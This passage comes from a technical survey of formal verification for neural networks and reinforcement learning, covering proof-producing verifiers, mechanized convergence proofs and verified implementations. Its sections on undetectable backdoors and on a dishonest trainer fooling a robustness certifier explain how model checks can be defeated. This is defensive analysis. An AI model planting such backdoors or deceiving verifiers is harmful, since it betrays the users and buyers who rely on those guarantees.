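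| MNIST_FC (digits) | 512–1,024 | 215 | 207 | 520 s | 263 s |

Isac and colleagues report valid proofs in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the table supports this only if we exclude answers without a finished check. Of the 598 answers, 527 (88 per cent) have a complete proof that passed the check. PICID settled 54 of the others while simplifying the problem at the start, a stage its proofs do not cover. In another 12 cases, the checker ran out of time or memory. The remaining five proofs contained gaps or errors.

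Four of those five were for CERSYVE, which has only ten answers in the table. In one CERSYVE problem, PICID reported that a false property was true. It had marked a gap in its proof where it could not confirm its own calculation, so a user who required a complete proof would have rejected the answer.

Writing proofs in the Alethe format made Marabou 1.2 to 1.6 times slower on true properties than writing them in its own format. A bigger drawback is that tools that produce proofs can't use some of the fastest methods. NeuralSAT, another verifier, confirmed 135 ACAS Xu properties in an average of 76 seconds each. But its checker accepted only 58 of the proofs within the time and memory limits, and it relies on floating-point arithmetic.

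Proofs can also be very large. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues found that an average proof for ACAS Xu contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers. Marabou ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on 57 of 180 problems. Their remedy works backwards from each contradiction, keeps only the lemmas used to derive it, and then drops any that turn out to be unnecessary. In the small example above, the left-hand side could not exceed −1, so a lemma that had lowered this limit by only 0.5 would be unnecessary.

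This reduced the average ACAS Xu proof to about 53,000 lists and its checking time from 66 to 8 seconds, but verification took 11 per cent longer. On six benchmarks, the method the researchers judged best made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller and lengthened verification by 7 to 20 per cent.

Another approach is to prove part of the verifier correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) does this for VERAPAK, a verifier that repeatedly divides a region of inputs into smaller ones. The paper proves that the smaller regions cover the original exactly, without overlapping, and that the process eventually stops. The proof holds for every run, so this part needs no certificates. However, the proof is about a model of the Python code, in which numbers are exact, and it takes the behaviour of a sorting function as an axiom. The separate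 tools that decide whether each small region is safe also remain in the TCB.

### A robustness check and an attack on its predecessor

A model's answer is robust at a given input if no change to that input of size up to *ε* alters the answer. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, check this without splitting the problem into cases.

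A classifier gives each class a score and chooses the class with the highest. For each pair of classes, the certifier calculates a number *L* such that moving the input by a distance *d* changes the gap between their scores by at most *Ld*. It finds *L* by multiplying upper bounds on how much each layer of the network can stretch distances. The bound for ReLU is 1, since it never stretches them. If the winning score leads each of the others by more than *εL*, using the *L* for that pair, the answer is robust, meaning that moving the input by up to *ε* cannot change it.

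Suppose the winner leads by 2 points and *L* is 4. A change of size 0.4 can reduce the lead by at most 1.6, so the certifier approves the answer. A change of size 0.5 could erase the lead, so the certifier does not approve the answer for changes that large. The certifier calculates the values of *L* once, and then checking each new answer takes only a few subtractions and comparisons.

Tobler and colleagues took the idea from an earlier, unverified certifier by Leino and colleagues, and found that a dishonest trainer could fool it. They trained a digit classifier with no special protection, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. A bug made the certifier calculate values of *L* far too small. It reported that the network was both correct and robust to changes up to size 1.58 on 98.42 per cent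 of 10,000 test images. The researchers found changes within that limit that altered the network's answer for 8,682 of the images reported as robust.

A second bug made the certifier approve any answer whose scores were all equal, for changes of any size. Tests on honestly trained models would probably not have exposed either bug. But a checker also has to withstand models designed to deceive it, because the point of checking a model is to avoid trusting its trainer.

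Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier, which calculates with exact fractions, and proved it correct in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic prover. The TCB now includes Dafny and the formal description of the network, which ignores the rounding that occurs when the network runs. The certifier can also reject robust answers, because *L* allows for the worst case anywhere in the input space. It checks only robustness, whereas PICID can check any property expressible as linear conditions on the inputs and outputs.

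### Properties that nobody can write down

A checker needs a formal property to check, and for many tasks nobody has one. Engineers can describe "straight ahead and approaching" with limits on five measurements, but they have no similar formula for every picture of a pedestrian. Cordeiro and colleagues note that there is usually no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in use. Researchers therefore tend to check small regions around the training examples, and the guarantee does not cover a pedestrian who looks unlike any in those examples.

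Different tools may interpret even a written property differently. Verifiers commonly read the network from an ONNX file and the property from a VNN-LIB file. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that neither format has a formally defined meaning. ONNX's documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence without a mathematical definition. The verifier and the software that runs the network could therefore interpret the same file differently.

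A property proved of the network's numbers may also fail to hold for the physical quantities they stand for. Komendantskaya gives the example of a network that controls a car's braking, with distances and speeds rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. If an engineer uses the wrong scale when writing the property, the verifier can correctly prove a claim about the wrong distances. She therefore asks for two more proofs, one that the property carries over to physical units and one that the whole system is then safe.

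New specification languages such as Vehicle and CAISAR reduce these risks by letting engineers write a property once, in a readable form, and translating it for the verifier automatically. Someone still has to define what a pedestrian looks like, and these languages do not help with that.

### Models that are too large

The largest network in the proof-production studies above has 1,750 neurons, in seven layers of 250. Isac and colleagues mention a verifier that was itself fully verified in Rocq, but it handles only a few neurons. Large language models have billions of weights, so they are far too large for these methods.

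Faster computers alone are unlikely to close this gap, because the time a verifier needs can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose merging similar neurons to form a smaller network whose range of possible outputs includes everything the original can produce. One part of the proof shows that the property holds for the smaller network, and the other shows that the smaller network covers the original. They describe this as work in progress and had not yet tested how much it helps.

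A better reply to the objection is that some important networks are small enough that checking the trained model is already practical. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each, and a mistake by one of them could contribute to a collision.

### Backdoors that a trainer can hide

A backdoor in a model is a hidden way to control its answers. Suppose a bank buys a model that decides on loans. If the model has a backdoor, its trainer could turn a refusal into an approval by telling the customer to change a few insignificant details in the application.

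Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, a trainer can hide such a backdoor from any efficient test. They gave two main constructions:

- **A backdoor that testing cannot find.** The trainer adds a component that looks for a valid digital signature hidden in the input and changes the answer if it finds one. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a tester has practically no chance of finding an input that triggers the backdoor. Someone who studies the weights might notice the extra component.
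- **A backdoor that studying the weights cannot reveal.** This works for certain learning methods that begin by drawing random numbers. The trainer follows the method exactly but draws the numbers from a doctored source, which no efficient program can distinguish from the correct one.

An accuracy bound like MLCert's gives no protection against a backdoor. The backdoored model belongs to the class the bound covers, and its measured accuracy is genuine, so the bound is true. But inputs that trigger the backdoor almost never occur in an honest sample, so they have almost no effect on accuracy.

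A correct robustness checker will not approve an answer that a backdoor can change with a small enough alteration to the input. If an efficient checker did approve the answers of honestly trained models of the second kind, it would distinguish them from backdoored models. By the theorem, no efficient program can do this. For these models, any efficient checker that never approves a false claim must therefore reject nearly everything, including robust answers from honestly trained models.

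The second construction applies only to particular learning methods, and it does not show that backdoors of this kind are common. A completed proof covers inputs that contain triggers. If a verifier has proved that a collision-avoidance network never reports "clear of conflict" in a certain region, no backdoor can make it do so there. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a defence that adds random noise to the input many times and combines the answers. This can neutralise a backdoor if its trigger is small compared with the noise, but the user has to trust that the trigger is that small.

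If a model is too large to verify, the remaining option is to control its training. The second construction works only if the trainer chooses the random numbers, so a buyer could supply them and demand evidence that the trainer used them. The buyer's guarantee would then depend on the training procedure again.

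## Proving that a learning algorithm converges

If a guarantee concerns the training procedure, taking the learner out of the TCB requires proving that its algorithm works. Vajjha (2022), in *On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control*, says that users of such an algorithm have to trust, among other things, that the correctness proof has no gaps and that the code does what the algorithm on paper does. A mechanized proof deals with the gaps, but showing that the code matches the algorithm requires a separate argument.

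In reinforcement learning, the property to prove is usually that the algorithm converges to an optimal policy. In a talk about CertRL, Vajjha and colleagues noted that implementations usually assume this convergence implicitly.

### Value iteration in CertRL

CertRL contains Rocq proofs about two algorithms, value iteration and policy iteration. Both calculate the best policy for an MDP from its transition probabilities and rewards. Vajjha and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions and a discount factor *γ* of at least 0 and less than 1.

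Value iteration is the repeated calculation from the "finish" and "wait" example. In each round, it replaces the estimated value *V*(*s*) of every state with

(*BV*)(*s*) = max over *a* of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*)],

where *r*(*s*, *a*) is the average immediate reward and the sum runs over the possible next states *s′*. The rule *B*, which turns one set of estimates into another, is called the Bellman optimality operator. For the cleaning robot, with *γ* = 0.9 and a start at zero, it gives these results:

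| Round | High battery | Low battery | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.87 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 7.09 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 0.90 | 6.24 |
| 3 | 2.27 | 1.47 | 5.62 |
| Limit | 7.87 | 7.09 | 0 |

The largest error shrinks by at least a tenth in every round. The proof that this always happens, and that the limit is the value of the best policy, has four steps:

1. *B* is a contraction with factor *γ*. Suppose two sets of estimates, *V* and *W*, differ by at most *d* in any state. For a given action, the immediate reward is the same in both calculations, and the averages of *V* and *W* over the next states differ by at most *d*. The two values of that action therefore differ by at most *γd*. Since this is true of every action, the maxima also differ by at most *γd*.
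2. By the Banach fixed point theorem, a contraction on a suitable space leaves exactly one point unchanged, and applying it repeatedly leads to that point from any start. Call this fixed point *V*\*.
3. Let *π* be the greedy policy, which takes an action with the highest value in the calculation of *BV*\*. Let *B*_*π* be the same operator with *π*'s action in place of the maximum. Then *B*_*π* *V*\* = *BV*\* = *V*\*, so *V*\* is a fixed point of *B*_*π*. But *B*_*π* is a contraction too, and its only fixed point is the value of *π*. The greedy policy therefore has the value *V*\*.
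4. No policy does better. If *σ* is any policy with value *V*_*σ*, choosing the best action for one step is at least as good as following *σ*, so *V*_*σ* ≤ *BV*_*σ*. Applying *B* to both sides preserves the inequality, which gives *V*_*σ* ≤ *BV*_*σ* ≤ *B*²*V*_*σ* ≤ … . This sequence tends to *V*\*, so *V*_*σ* ≤ *V*\*.

### Metric coinduction and the Giry monad

On paper, "this sequence tends to *V*\*" is enough to finish the fourth step. A proof assistant normally requires an argument about limits, in which the prover picks a small distance, finds a round after which the estimates stay within that distance of *V*\*, and derives the inequality from that. Metric coinduction replaces all such arguments with one rule. If at least one point has a property, and both a contraction and taking limits preserve it, then the contraction's fixed point has the property too.

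The fourth step applies the rule to the property *V*_*σ* ≤ *W*, where *W* is a set of estimates. The estimates *V*_*σ* have this property, and both *B* and limits preserve it, so *V*_*σ* ≤ *V*\*.

The Giry monad treats probability distributions as ordinary data and provides a standard operation for chaining random steps together. Suppose the robot starts with a high battery, cleans when the battery is high and recharges when it is low. After one step, the battery is high with probability 0.7. Chaining a second step gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.79. The policy's value is the sum of the discounted expected rewards at each step, 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.81 × 0.79 + … . Each term depends only on the distribution at that step, so the proof does not have to define probabilities for infinitely long histories. Vajjha gives both techniques as examples of proof methods that suit a proof assistant's logic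 better than traditional set theory does.

### Policy iteration and runs of fixed length

Policy iteration calculates the exact value of the current policy, then switches to the policy that is greedy for those values. Vajjha and colleagues prove that each new policy is at least as good as the one before, and that a policy is optimal if this step no longer improves its value. Only finitely many policies assign one action to each state, so the process has to stop.

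The cleaning robot has four such policies. The algorithm starts from "always clean", which is worth −6.3 when the battery is high, and first moves to "always recharge", which is worth 0. It makes this change because recharging postpones the losses that would follow from always cleaning. The next policy is "clean when high, recharge when low", worth 7.9. The next calculation changes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

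Their third result concerns processes that end after a fixed number of steps, where the best action may depend on how many steps are left. Applying *B* to the best value with *n* steps left gives the best value with *n* + 1 steps left. The early rows of the robot's table are therefore exact answers for the version of its problem that ends after a fixed number of steps. For example, with three steps left and a high battery, the most the robot can expect to earn is 2.27.

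### Stopping after finitely many rounds

CertRL's theorem about value iteration describes the limit, but a program has to stop after finitely many rounds. Suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 1 and *γ* = 0.9. Since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, all values lie between −10 and 10, and estimates that start at zero are wrong by at most 10. After *n* rounds, the error is at most 10 × 0.9ⁿ. This bound is 0.0106 after 65 rounds and 0.0096 after 66, so 66 rounds are enough for an accuracy of 0.01.

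Programs more often stop when a round changes every estimate by less than some threshold *θ*. Each later round would change the estimates by at most *γ* times as much as the one before, so the later changes would add up to less than *γθ* + *γ*²*θ* + … = *γθ*/(1 − *γ*). With *γ* = 0.9 and *θ* = 0.001, the estimates are within 0.009 of the best values. The greedy policy for these estimates has a value that is also within 0.009 of them, so it loses at most 0.018 compared with the best policy.

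These bounds are textbook results that follow from the contraction property, but the CertRL paper does not state them as theorems. An engineer who relies on CertRL for a program that stops after 66 rounds must either mechanize a proof of the bound or list the bound as trusted mathematics.

*Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (Chevallier and Fleuriot, 2021) comes closer to what a program needs by proving that value iteration produces a policy within any chosen distance *ε* of the best in finite time. It also proves that policy iteration finishes in finite time. The proof uses its own definition of an MDP, so anyone who combines it with CertRL has to check that the two definitions agree. Other researchers have verified executable planners of this kind.

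### Why learning from samples is harder

*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) classifies these results as dynamic programming, not reinforcement learning, because the algorithms involve no randomness. Value iteration is given the transition probabilities, so it can calculate an exact average over the possible next states. Most reinforcement learning algorithms are given only the one state that follows.

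Q-learning, one of the oldest such learners, keeps an estimate *q*(*s*, *a*) for each action in each state. When action *a* in state *s* earns a reward *r* and leads to state *s′*, it changes that estimate to

*q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* max over *b* of *q*(*s′*, *b*) − *q*(*s*, *a*)],

where the step size *α* controls how far one observation moves the estimate. Suppose all the robot's estimates are zero and *α* = 0.5. If it cleans on a low battery and succeeds, the estimate for doing so rises to 0.5. If it tries again and gets stranded, the estimate drops to −4.75. The correct value is about 3.3. With *α* fixed at 0.5, the estimate would go on jumping about forever.

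The step sizes therefore have to shrink, but not too fast. The usual conditions, from Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro in 1951, are that the step sizes add up to infinity and their squares add up to a finite number. The second condition limits the total effect of the noise, and the first lets the learner recover from a bad start. Suppose the steps are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which have a finite sum, and each moves the estimate that fraction of the way towards a fixed, noiseless target. The fraction of the initial error that remains is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which always stays above one half.

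### Dvoretzky's theorem in Rocq and Isabelle

The general theory of such procedures is called stochastic approximation. In 1956, Aryeh Dvoretzky proved a theorem that covers many of them. Let *x*ₙ be the estimate at step *n* and *x*\* the target. The next estimate is *T*ₙ + *W*ₙ, where *T*ₙ depends on the history so far and *W*ₙ is noise. The theorem assumes that:

- the noise is zero on average, whatever has happened before, and its variances have a finite sum;
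- |*T*ₙ − *x*\*| ≤ max(*a*ₙ, (1 + *b*ₙ)|*x*ₙ − *x*\*| − *c*ₙ), where *a*ₙ, *b*ₙ and *c*ₙ are non-negative, *a*ₙ tends to zero, the *b*ₙ have a finite sum and the *c*ₙ add up to infinity.

The inequality means that, without noise, each step would move the estimate about *c*ₙ closer to the target, apart from a small expansion *b*ₙ and a tolerance *a*ₙ that shrinks to zero. The conclusion is that *x*ₙ converges to *x*\* with probability 1, also called almost sure convergence.

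*Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem* (2022) presents a mechanized proof, in Rocq, of a stochastic approximation theorem for estimates that are single numbers. Vajjha, Trager and colleagues know of no earlier mechanized proof of any theorem in stochastic approximation. They followed a very short proof from 1959, but first had to build a probability library that included conditional expectation, the average of a quantity given what has happened so far.

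Writing out every detail showed that some of the published mathematics was vague or too narrow. The 1959 proof did not say whether *T*ₙ is a fixed function of the earlier estimates or may be random, so Vajjha and colleagues proved the theorem for both cases. The published proof of a lemma about infinite series covered only positive terms, but Dvoretzky's theorem needs the lemma for terms that may be zero. Vajjha and colleagues also found that one of Dvoretzky's technical assumptions was unnecessary.

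Chevallier (2024), in *Verification using Formalised Mathematics and Theorem Proving of Reinforcement and Deep Learning*, proved the theorem independently in Isabelle. He objects that the main Rocq version, in which *T*ₙ is a fixed function, is not quite Dvoretzky's theorem. But Vajjha and colleagues note that Dvoretzky treated both fixed and random *T*ₙ, and they also prove the random case. Chevallier's version adds the assumption that any product of finitely many noise terms has a finite average. Noise with a finite variance but occasional enormous values could violate this assumption. Two theorems with the same name can therefore cover different cases, although the added assumption does no harm for a learner with bounded rewards and estimates.

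Neither group had proved that Q-learning converges when it published. Vajjha and colleagues planned the proof as future work, and Chevallier described himself as "very close". The Rocq proofs are in IBM's *FormalML* repository, which IBM labels an alpha release and an exploratory research project.

Zhang argues that Chevallier's work left a gap. Some early versions of Q-learning set the step size from the number of visits to each state-action pair, and their convergence follows easily from Dvoretzky's theorem. The usual modern version uses a single step size that shrinks with time, regardless of which estimate the learner updates. The proof must then also show that every state-action pair comes up often enough for its own step sizes to add up to infinity. This requires a formal account of the infinite random history that produces the visits, and Chevallier did not have one.

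### Zhang's proof for Q-learning

Zhang proved in Lean that the estimates of Q-learning converge to the correct values with probability 1. The theorem covers samples from a single continuing history, in which each state depends on the one before. Its conditions exclude many practical programs:

| Condition | Example that violates it |
|---|---|
| There are finitely many states and actions, with a separate estimate for each pair | A neural network estimates values from camera images |
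| A fixed policy chooses the actions during training | The learner increasingly picks actions that look good so far |
| Every state–action pair can eventually follow every other (the chain is irreducible) | The robot never tries cleaning on a low battery |
| Returns to a pair are not confined to multiples of some number above 1 (the chain is aperiodic) | The system strictly alternates between two groups of states |
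| The step size at time *t* is 1/(*t* + 2)^*ν*, with *ν* between 2/3 and 1 | The step size is constant |
| The reward is a fixed function of the state and action | The robot's reward for cleaning on a low battery depends on whether it gets stranded |

To satisfy the last condition, the engineers would have to redesign the robot's MDP, for example by adding a state for being stranded.

The third condition conflicts with the manufacturer's promise that the robot never gets stranded, because a robot that keeps trying every action will sometimes clean on a low battery. One solution is to count the monitor as part of the environment. If the learner chooses "clean" on a low battery, the monitor makes the robot recharge instead, and the learner sees the result. The theorem can then apply to this altered MDP, whose best policy is the best one that the monitor permits.

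Zhang also proved convergence for linear temporal difference (TD) learning, which estimates the value of one fixed policy. It calculates each state's value as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the state, instead of storing the values in a table. The proof has the same chain and step-size conditions. It also assumes that no feature is a weighted sum of the others and that the update uses the policy's average reward in each state. The weights converge, but the resulting value estimates may be wrong. For example, if the only feature is the number 1 for both battery levels, the learner must give both levels the same value. For the policy "clean when high, recharge when low", its estimate converges to about 7.7, while the true values are 7.9 and 7.1.

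The proof combines four ideas:

1. Split each update into the average update, taken over how often each situation occurs in the long run, and the noise around it.
2. Find a measure of the distance to the target that the average update reduces. For linear TD, half the squared ordinary distance works. For Q-learning, the Bellman operator reduces the largest error, but the largest error is not a smooth function, which the proof requires. Zhang therefore uses the *p*-norm, (Σ|*error*|^*p*)^(1/*p*), which is smooth and gets close to the largest error when *p* is large. With *γ* = 0.9 and four state–action pairs that occur equally often, *p* = 55 is enough. This number appears only in the proof, not in the program.
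3. Apply the Robbins–Siegmund theorem. As *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) explains, this theorem is for quantities that decrease on average, apart from errors with a finite sum. In the case Zhang uses, if the expected next value of a non-negative quantity *z* is at most (1 − *α*)*z* + *Cα*², where *C* is a constant and *α* meets the usual step-size conditions, then *z* tends to zero with probability 1.
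4. Deal with samples that depend on one another. The next state depends on the present one, so the noise in a single step is not zero on average. Zhang groups the steps into blocks and compares the estimates only at the start of each block. Over a block, the chain has time to forget where it began, and what remains of the bias is small enough for the theorem.

The limits on *ν* come from the fourth idea. Zhang calls them an artefact of the technique and expects *ν* = 1 to be straightforward to add. If the samples are independent, the mechanized theorem allows any step sizes that satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions. Zhang's accompanying library, *RL Theory in Lean*, contains both versions.

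*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that convergence of the estimates also makes the greedy policy optimal in the limit. For the robot, the best action in each state has a value at least 0.79 higher than the other's, so the greedy policy is optimal once every estimate is within 0.39 of its true value. But almost sure convergence does not establish when that will happen. Zhang expected that rates of convergence would not be hard to add, but had not mechanized them.

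### The effort and the errors it can prevent

Zhang started with no knowledge of Lean and finished the project in three months of part-time work, using language models to explain Lean, find existing lemmas and prove some small ones. The hardest part was proving that the expected update several steps ahead is an average weighted by the chain's transition probabilities. This fact looks obvious on paper, but its proof took about 1,000 lines, a tenth of the project. The proof needed probabilities for infinite histories, which CertRL did not need, and Lean defines conditional expectation very abstractly.

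*Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL* (2025) reports a similar experience with simpler algorithms, and writing them was not the main part of the work. The perceptron needed little beyond its classical proof, but gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model in the direction that reduces its error, required new lemmas about optimisation and integration.

Zhang's case for this effort is that convergence proofs in reinforcement learning are easy to get wrong. Researchers usually compare the learner's noisy path with the solution of an ordinary differential equation, a method with many technical details. Zhang gives three examples of published errors:

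- Thomas Degris, Martha White and Richard Sutton published a peer-reviewed convergence analysis of an actor-critic method in 2012. Their own erratum indicates that one of its major results is wrong.
- In 2021, Yi Wan and colleagues pointed out that an earlier peer-reviewed paper had offered only a pseudoproof of what became their main result.
- The second edition of Vivek Borkar's textbook on stochastic approximation acknowledges and repairs a major gap in the first.

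Zhang adds that experts know of other gaps that nobody has documented. Three cases do not establish an error rate, and none of them concerns the basic form of Q-learning, which researchers have proved convergent in several ways since 1992. Mechanizing that theorem removed little doubt about its truth. The main benefits of the mechanization are an exact list of conditions and a library that others can use for newer algorithms, where the risk of error is greater.

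In November 2025, Zhang judged that a language model could not have completed the project with little or no human help, mainly because it could not reliably translate theorems into formal statements or design a framework that others could extend. In 2026, researchers automated much of this work in a neighbouring field, stochastic optimisation. *ProofLoom* (2026) describes a fully automated system of language model agents that starts from a published algorithm, its convergence theorem and its proof. The system builds the formal definitions, missing theory and proof in Lean. If it cannot proceed, it can prove a missing fact, try another approach or rebuild its formal model of the algorithm.

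Another system, AutoOPT, mechanized the convergence theory of an optimisation method in 7,384 lines of Lean. According to *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026), a separate tool rechecked the ten main theorems against approved statements, and Lean's kernel accepted the project in 155 seconds. Some researchers now supply a mechanized proof with a new theorem, as in *The Exact Time-Uniform Rate Frontier for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026). The effort of mechanizing a known proof is therefore becoming a weaker reason to leave a learning algorithm in the TCB.

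### Deep reinforcement learning

There is no general convergence theorem to mechanize for most modern learning algorithms. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, so an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. This can prevent convergence even in a very simple case.

Suppose a learner estimates the values of two states as *w* and 2*w*. The first state leads to the second, and every reward is zero, so the correct weight is *w* = 0. If the learner trains only on steps from the first state, each TD update with *γ* = 0.9 changes *w* to

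*w* + *α*(0.9 × 2*w* − *w*) = (1 + 0.8*α*)*w*.

With *α* = 0.1, the weight grows by 8 per cent at each update, so a weight that starts at 1 passes 2,000 within 100 updates. Zhang's theorem for linear TD does not cover this case because it applies only to samples generated by following the policy itself, so that each state appears as often as the policy visits it.

Q-learning lacks that protection because it learns about the best policy while following another. Researchers were still studying its stability, even with linear estimates, in August 2026, when *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (2026) appeared.

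Theorems about training networks outside reinforcement learning also have narrow conditions. *The Exact Time-Uniform Rate Frontier for Stochastic Gradient Descent* concerns smooth convex problems, which have no poor local minima, but the error of a neural network is generally not convex. *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2026) covers only linear networks, whose layers together compute a linear function.

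The theorems also do not cover learners that change their behaviour as they learn, which include Q-learning with a changing policy and policy gradient methods such as PPO. Zhang expects that covering them would require major changes to the framework, because the chain of states then depends on the estimates. A developer who trains a neural network with PPO therefore cannot use any of these theorems to remove the learner from the TCB of a claim that the policy is optimal.

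### A badly chosen reward

A convergence theorem concerns the best policy for the rewards in the MDP, whether or not those rewards reflect what people want. Suppose the robot's programmer forgets the 10-point penalty for getting stranded and enters zero. "Always clean" is then worth 8.5 with a high battery, while "clean when high, recharge when low" is still worth 7.9. Value iteration converges to the values of "always clean", as the theorem guarantees, but a robot following that policy gets stranded 40 per cent of the times it cleans on a low battery.

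## Connecting the proof to the code that runs

A convergence theorem describes an algorithm, so it doesn't by itself guarantee anything about the program that implements it. Zhang's theorem covers Q-learning with real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, while a robot's software stores each estimate in 32 or 64 bits. Until someone proves that the theorem's result also holds for the program, the program stays in the TCB, even if a proof assistant has checked every step of the theorem.

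### How a program can depart from a proved algorithm

Most programs use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. A 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits. Between 4 and 8, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000048 apart, so adding less than half that amount to one of them leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the cleaning robot's estimate for cleaning on a high battery is close to its correct value of 7.87. The target that Q-learning calculates from one observation then differs from the estimate by at most about 0.5. With Zhang's step size and *ν* = 0.9, every update after about 11 million steps is too small to change the stored number. The program has then stopped learning, although the estimate in the theorem keeps approaching 7.87. The remaining error would probably be tiny, but showing that requires a separate argument.

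A proof can also use definitions that no computer can run, such as one that defines a policy's value as an infinite sum without giving a way to calculate it. Lean labels such definitions "noncomputable" and does not compile them. Isabelle can export only definitions written as functional programs, according to *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022).

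Programmers also make ordinary mistakes. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, give two examples from software that calculates the chance of reaching a given state in an MDP. The published pseudocode for one algorithm had an omission that affects only 1 of the 78 models in a standard benchmark set. In the other case, the program mcsta's implementation of a published algorithm diverged on some inputs.

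### Three ways to connect them

Researchers have used three main methods to connect a proof to a program:

- Write the algorithm as a program in the proof assistant's own language and prove theorems about that program.
- Start with an abstract algorithm, add the details of an implementation in stages, and prove that each stage preserves correctness. This is called refinement. The proof assistant then exports the last stage to an ordinary programming language.
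- Represent the code as data inside the proof assistant, prove what the data means, and print it in a language that a compiler accepts.

Each method replaces the hand-written program in the TCB with a compiler, an exporter or a printer. VeriPhy's pipeline for monitors also has a verified compiler, which most of the projects below lack.

### An automaton learner proved as a program

Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm learns an automaton that accepts exactly the words in an unknown language. It asks a teacher two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a particular word belongs to the language. An equivalence query proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or returns a counterexample, a word the automaton classifies wrongly. Researchers have used automata learning to find security flaws in implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic.

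Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, proved theorems about the same function that Lean compiles and runs. In their example, the language contains every word with an even number of *a*'s and an even number of *b*'s:

1. The learner finds that the empty word belongs to the language and that "a" and "b" do not. After a few more queries, it proposes an automaton with two states.
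2. The teacher replies that this automaton wrongly rejects "bb". The learner then notices that "a" and "b" behave differently when another "a" follows, so they must lead to different states. It proposes three states.
3. The teacher replies that this automaton wrongly accepts "bab". The learner proposes four states, which is correct.

Every counterexample leads to at least one new state, and the learner never proposes more states than the smallest correct automaton has, so the process must stop. Only the proof uses this limit on the number of states, and Lean drops proofs when it compiles a program. The program can therefore run even though it cannot calculate the limit, whose definition is noncomputable.

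The theorems guarantee that the learner stops, with a result no larger than the smallest correct automaton, if some finite automaton recognises the language and every counterexample from the teacher is genuine. The guarantee that the result is correct also requires that the teacher never confirm a wrong automaton.

The teacher in the example does not meet that last condition, because it tests each proposal on 500 random words of ten letters. Suppose the language contains every word except one word of 20 letters. The learner first proposes a one-state automaton that accepts everything, and the teacher finds no counterexample. The smallest correct automaton has 22 states, so the one-state automaton is within the theorem's size limit but wrong. In the example with even numbers of letters, Mascherbauer and Aichernig could confirm the answer afterwards because they already knew a correct automaton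 with four states.

The TCB therefore no longer includes the learner, but it still includes the teacher. When engineers study a real system, the teacher includes the code that sends words to the system and interprets its replies. The TCB also includes Lean's compiler and runtime. Tests of the verified zlib library found a buffer overflow in the runtime. Roughly three-quarters of the L\* development's about 2,400 lines are proofs.

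### Exporting a verified planner

*Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2025) uses refinement for an algorithm that finds good policies in MDPs with too many states to list. Its test problem is a ring of computers, each either working or broken. The chance that a computer works at the next step depends on its own state and its neighbour's, and the operator can restart one computer at a time. A ring of 19 computers has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 states.

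The algorithm estimates a state's value as a weighted sum of simple features, such as whether the third computer works. If the weights stop changing, a theorem limits the error:

(1 − *γ*) · (largest error in the estimates) ≤ 2*γ* · (Bellman error),

where the Bellman error is the most that one application of the Bellman optimality operator changes any estimate. With *γ* = 0.9, the estimates are within 18 times the Bellman error of the best possible values.

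The researchers first proved the algorithm correct, assuming that its components, such as the one that chooses the weights, meet their specifications. They then supplied the components, replaced mathematical objects with efficient data structures, and exported the result to Scala. About two-thirds of their 20,000 lines concern code generation, so a lot of work can remain after the mathematics is done.

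They also found gaps in the published algorithm. One definition left out part of the state that affects the result, which they took to be an oversight. The original paper didn't discuss how to keep variables in different parts of a calculation from sharing a name.

Choosing the weights requires linear programming, which means finding the best value of a weighted sum under linear conditions. Verifying a fast solver would have been a large project, so Schäffeler and Abdulaziz verified a checker instead. Suppose the problem is to maximise *x* + *y* when *x* + 2*y* ≤ 4 and 3*x* + *y* ≤ 7. A solver answers *x* = 2 and *y* = 1, for a total of 3. As in Marabou's proofs, it also supplies a multiplier for each condition, here 0.4 and 0.2, and the checker adds up the multiplied conditions:

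0.4(*x* + 2*y*) + 0.2(3*x* + *y*) = *x* + *y* ≤ 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 7 = 3.

Therefore, no solution can exceed 3. The check rejects any wrong answer from the solver, SoPlex, though SoPlex may fail to produce an answer that passes. The only remaining assumption about SoPlex, which it satisfies, is that it always gives the same answer to the same problem. This assumption is needed because the exported code treats the solver as a mathematical function, which can return only one result for each input.

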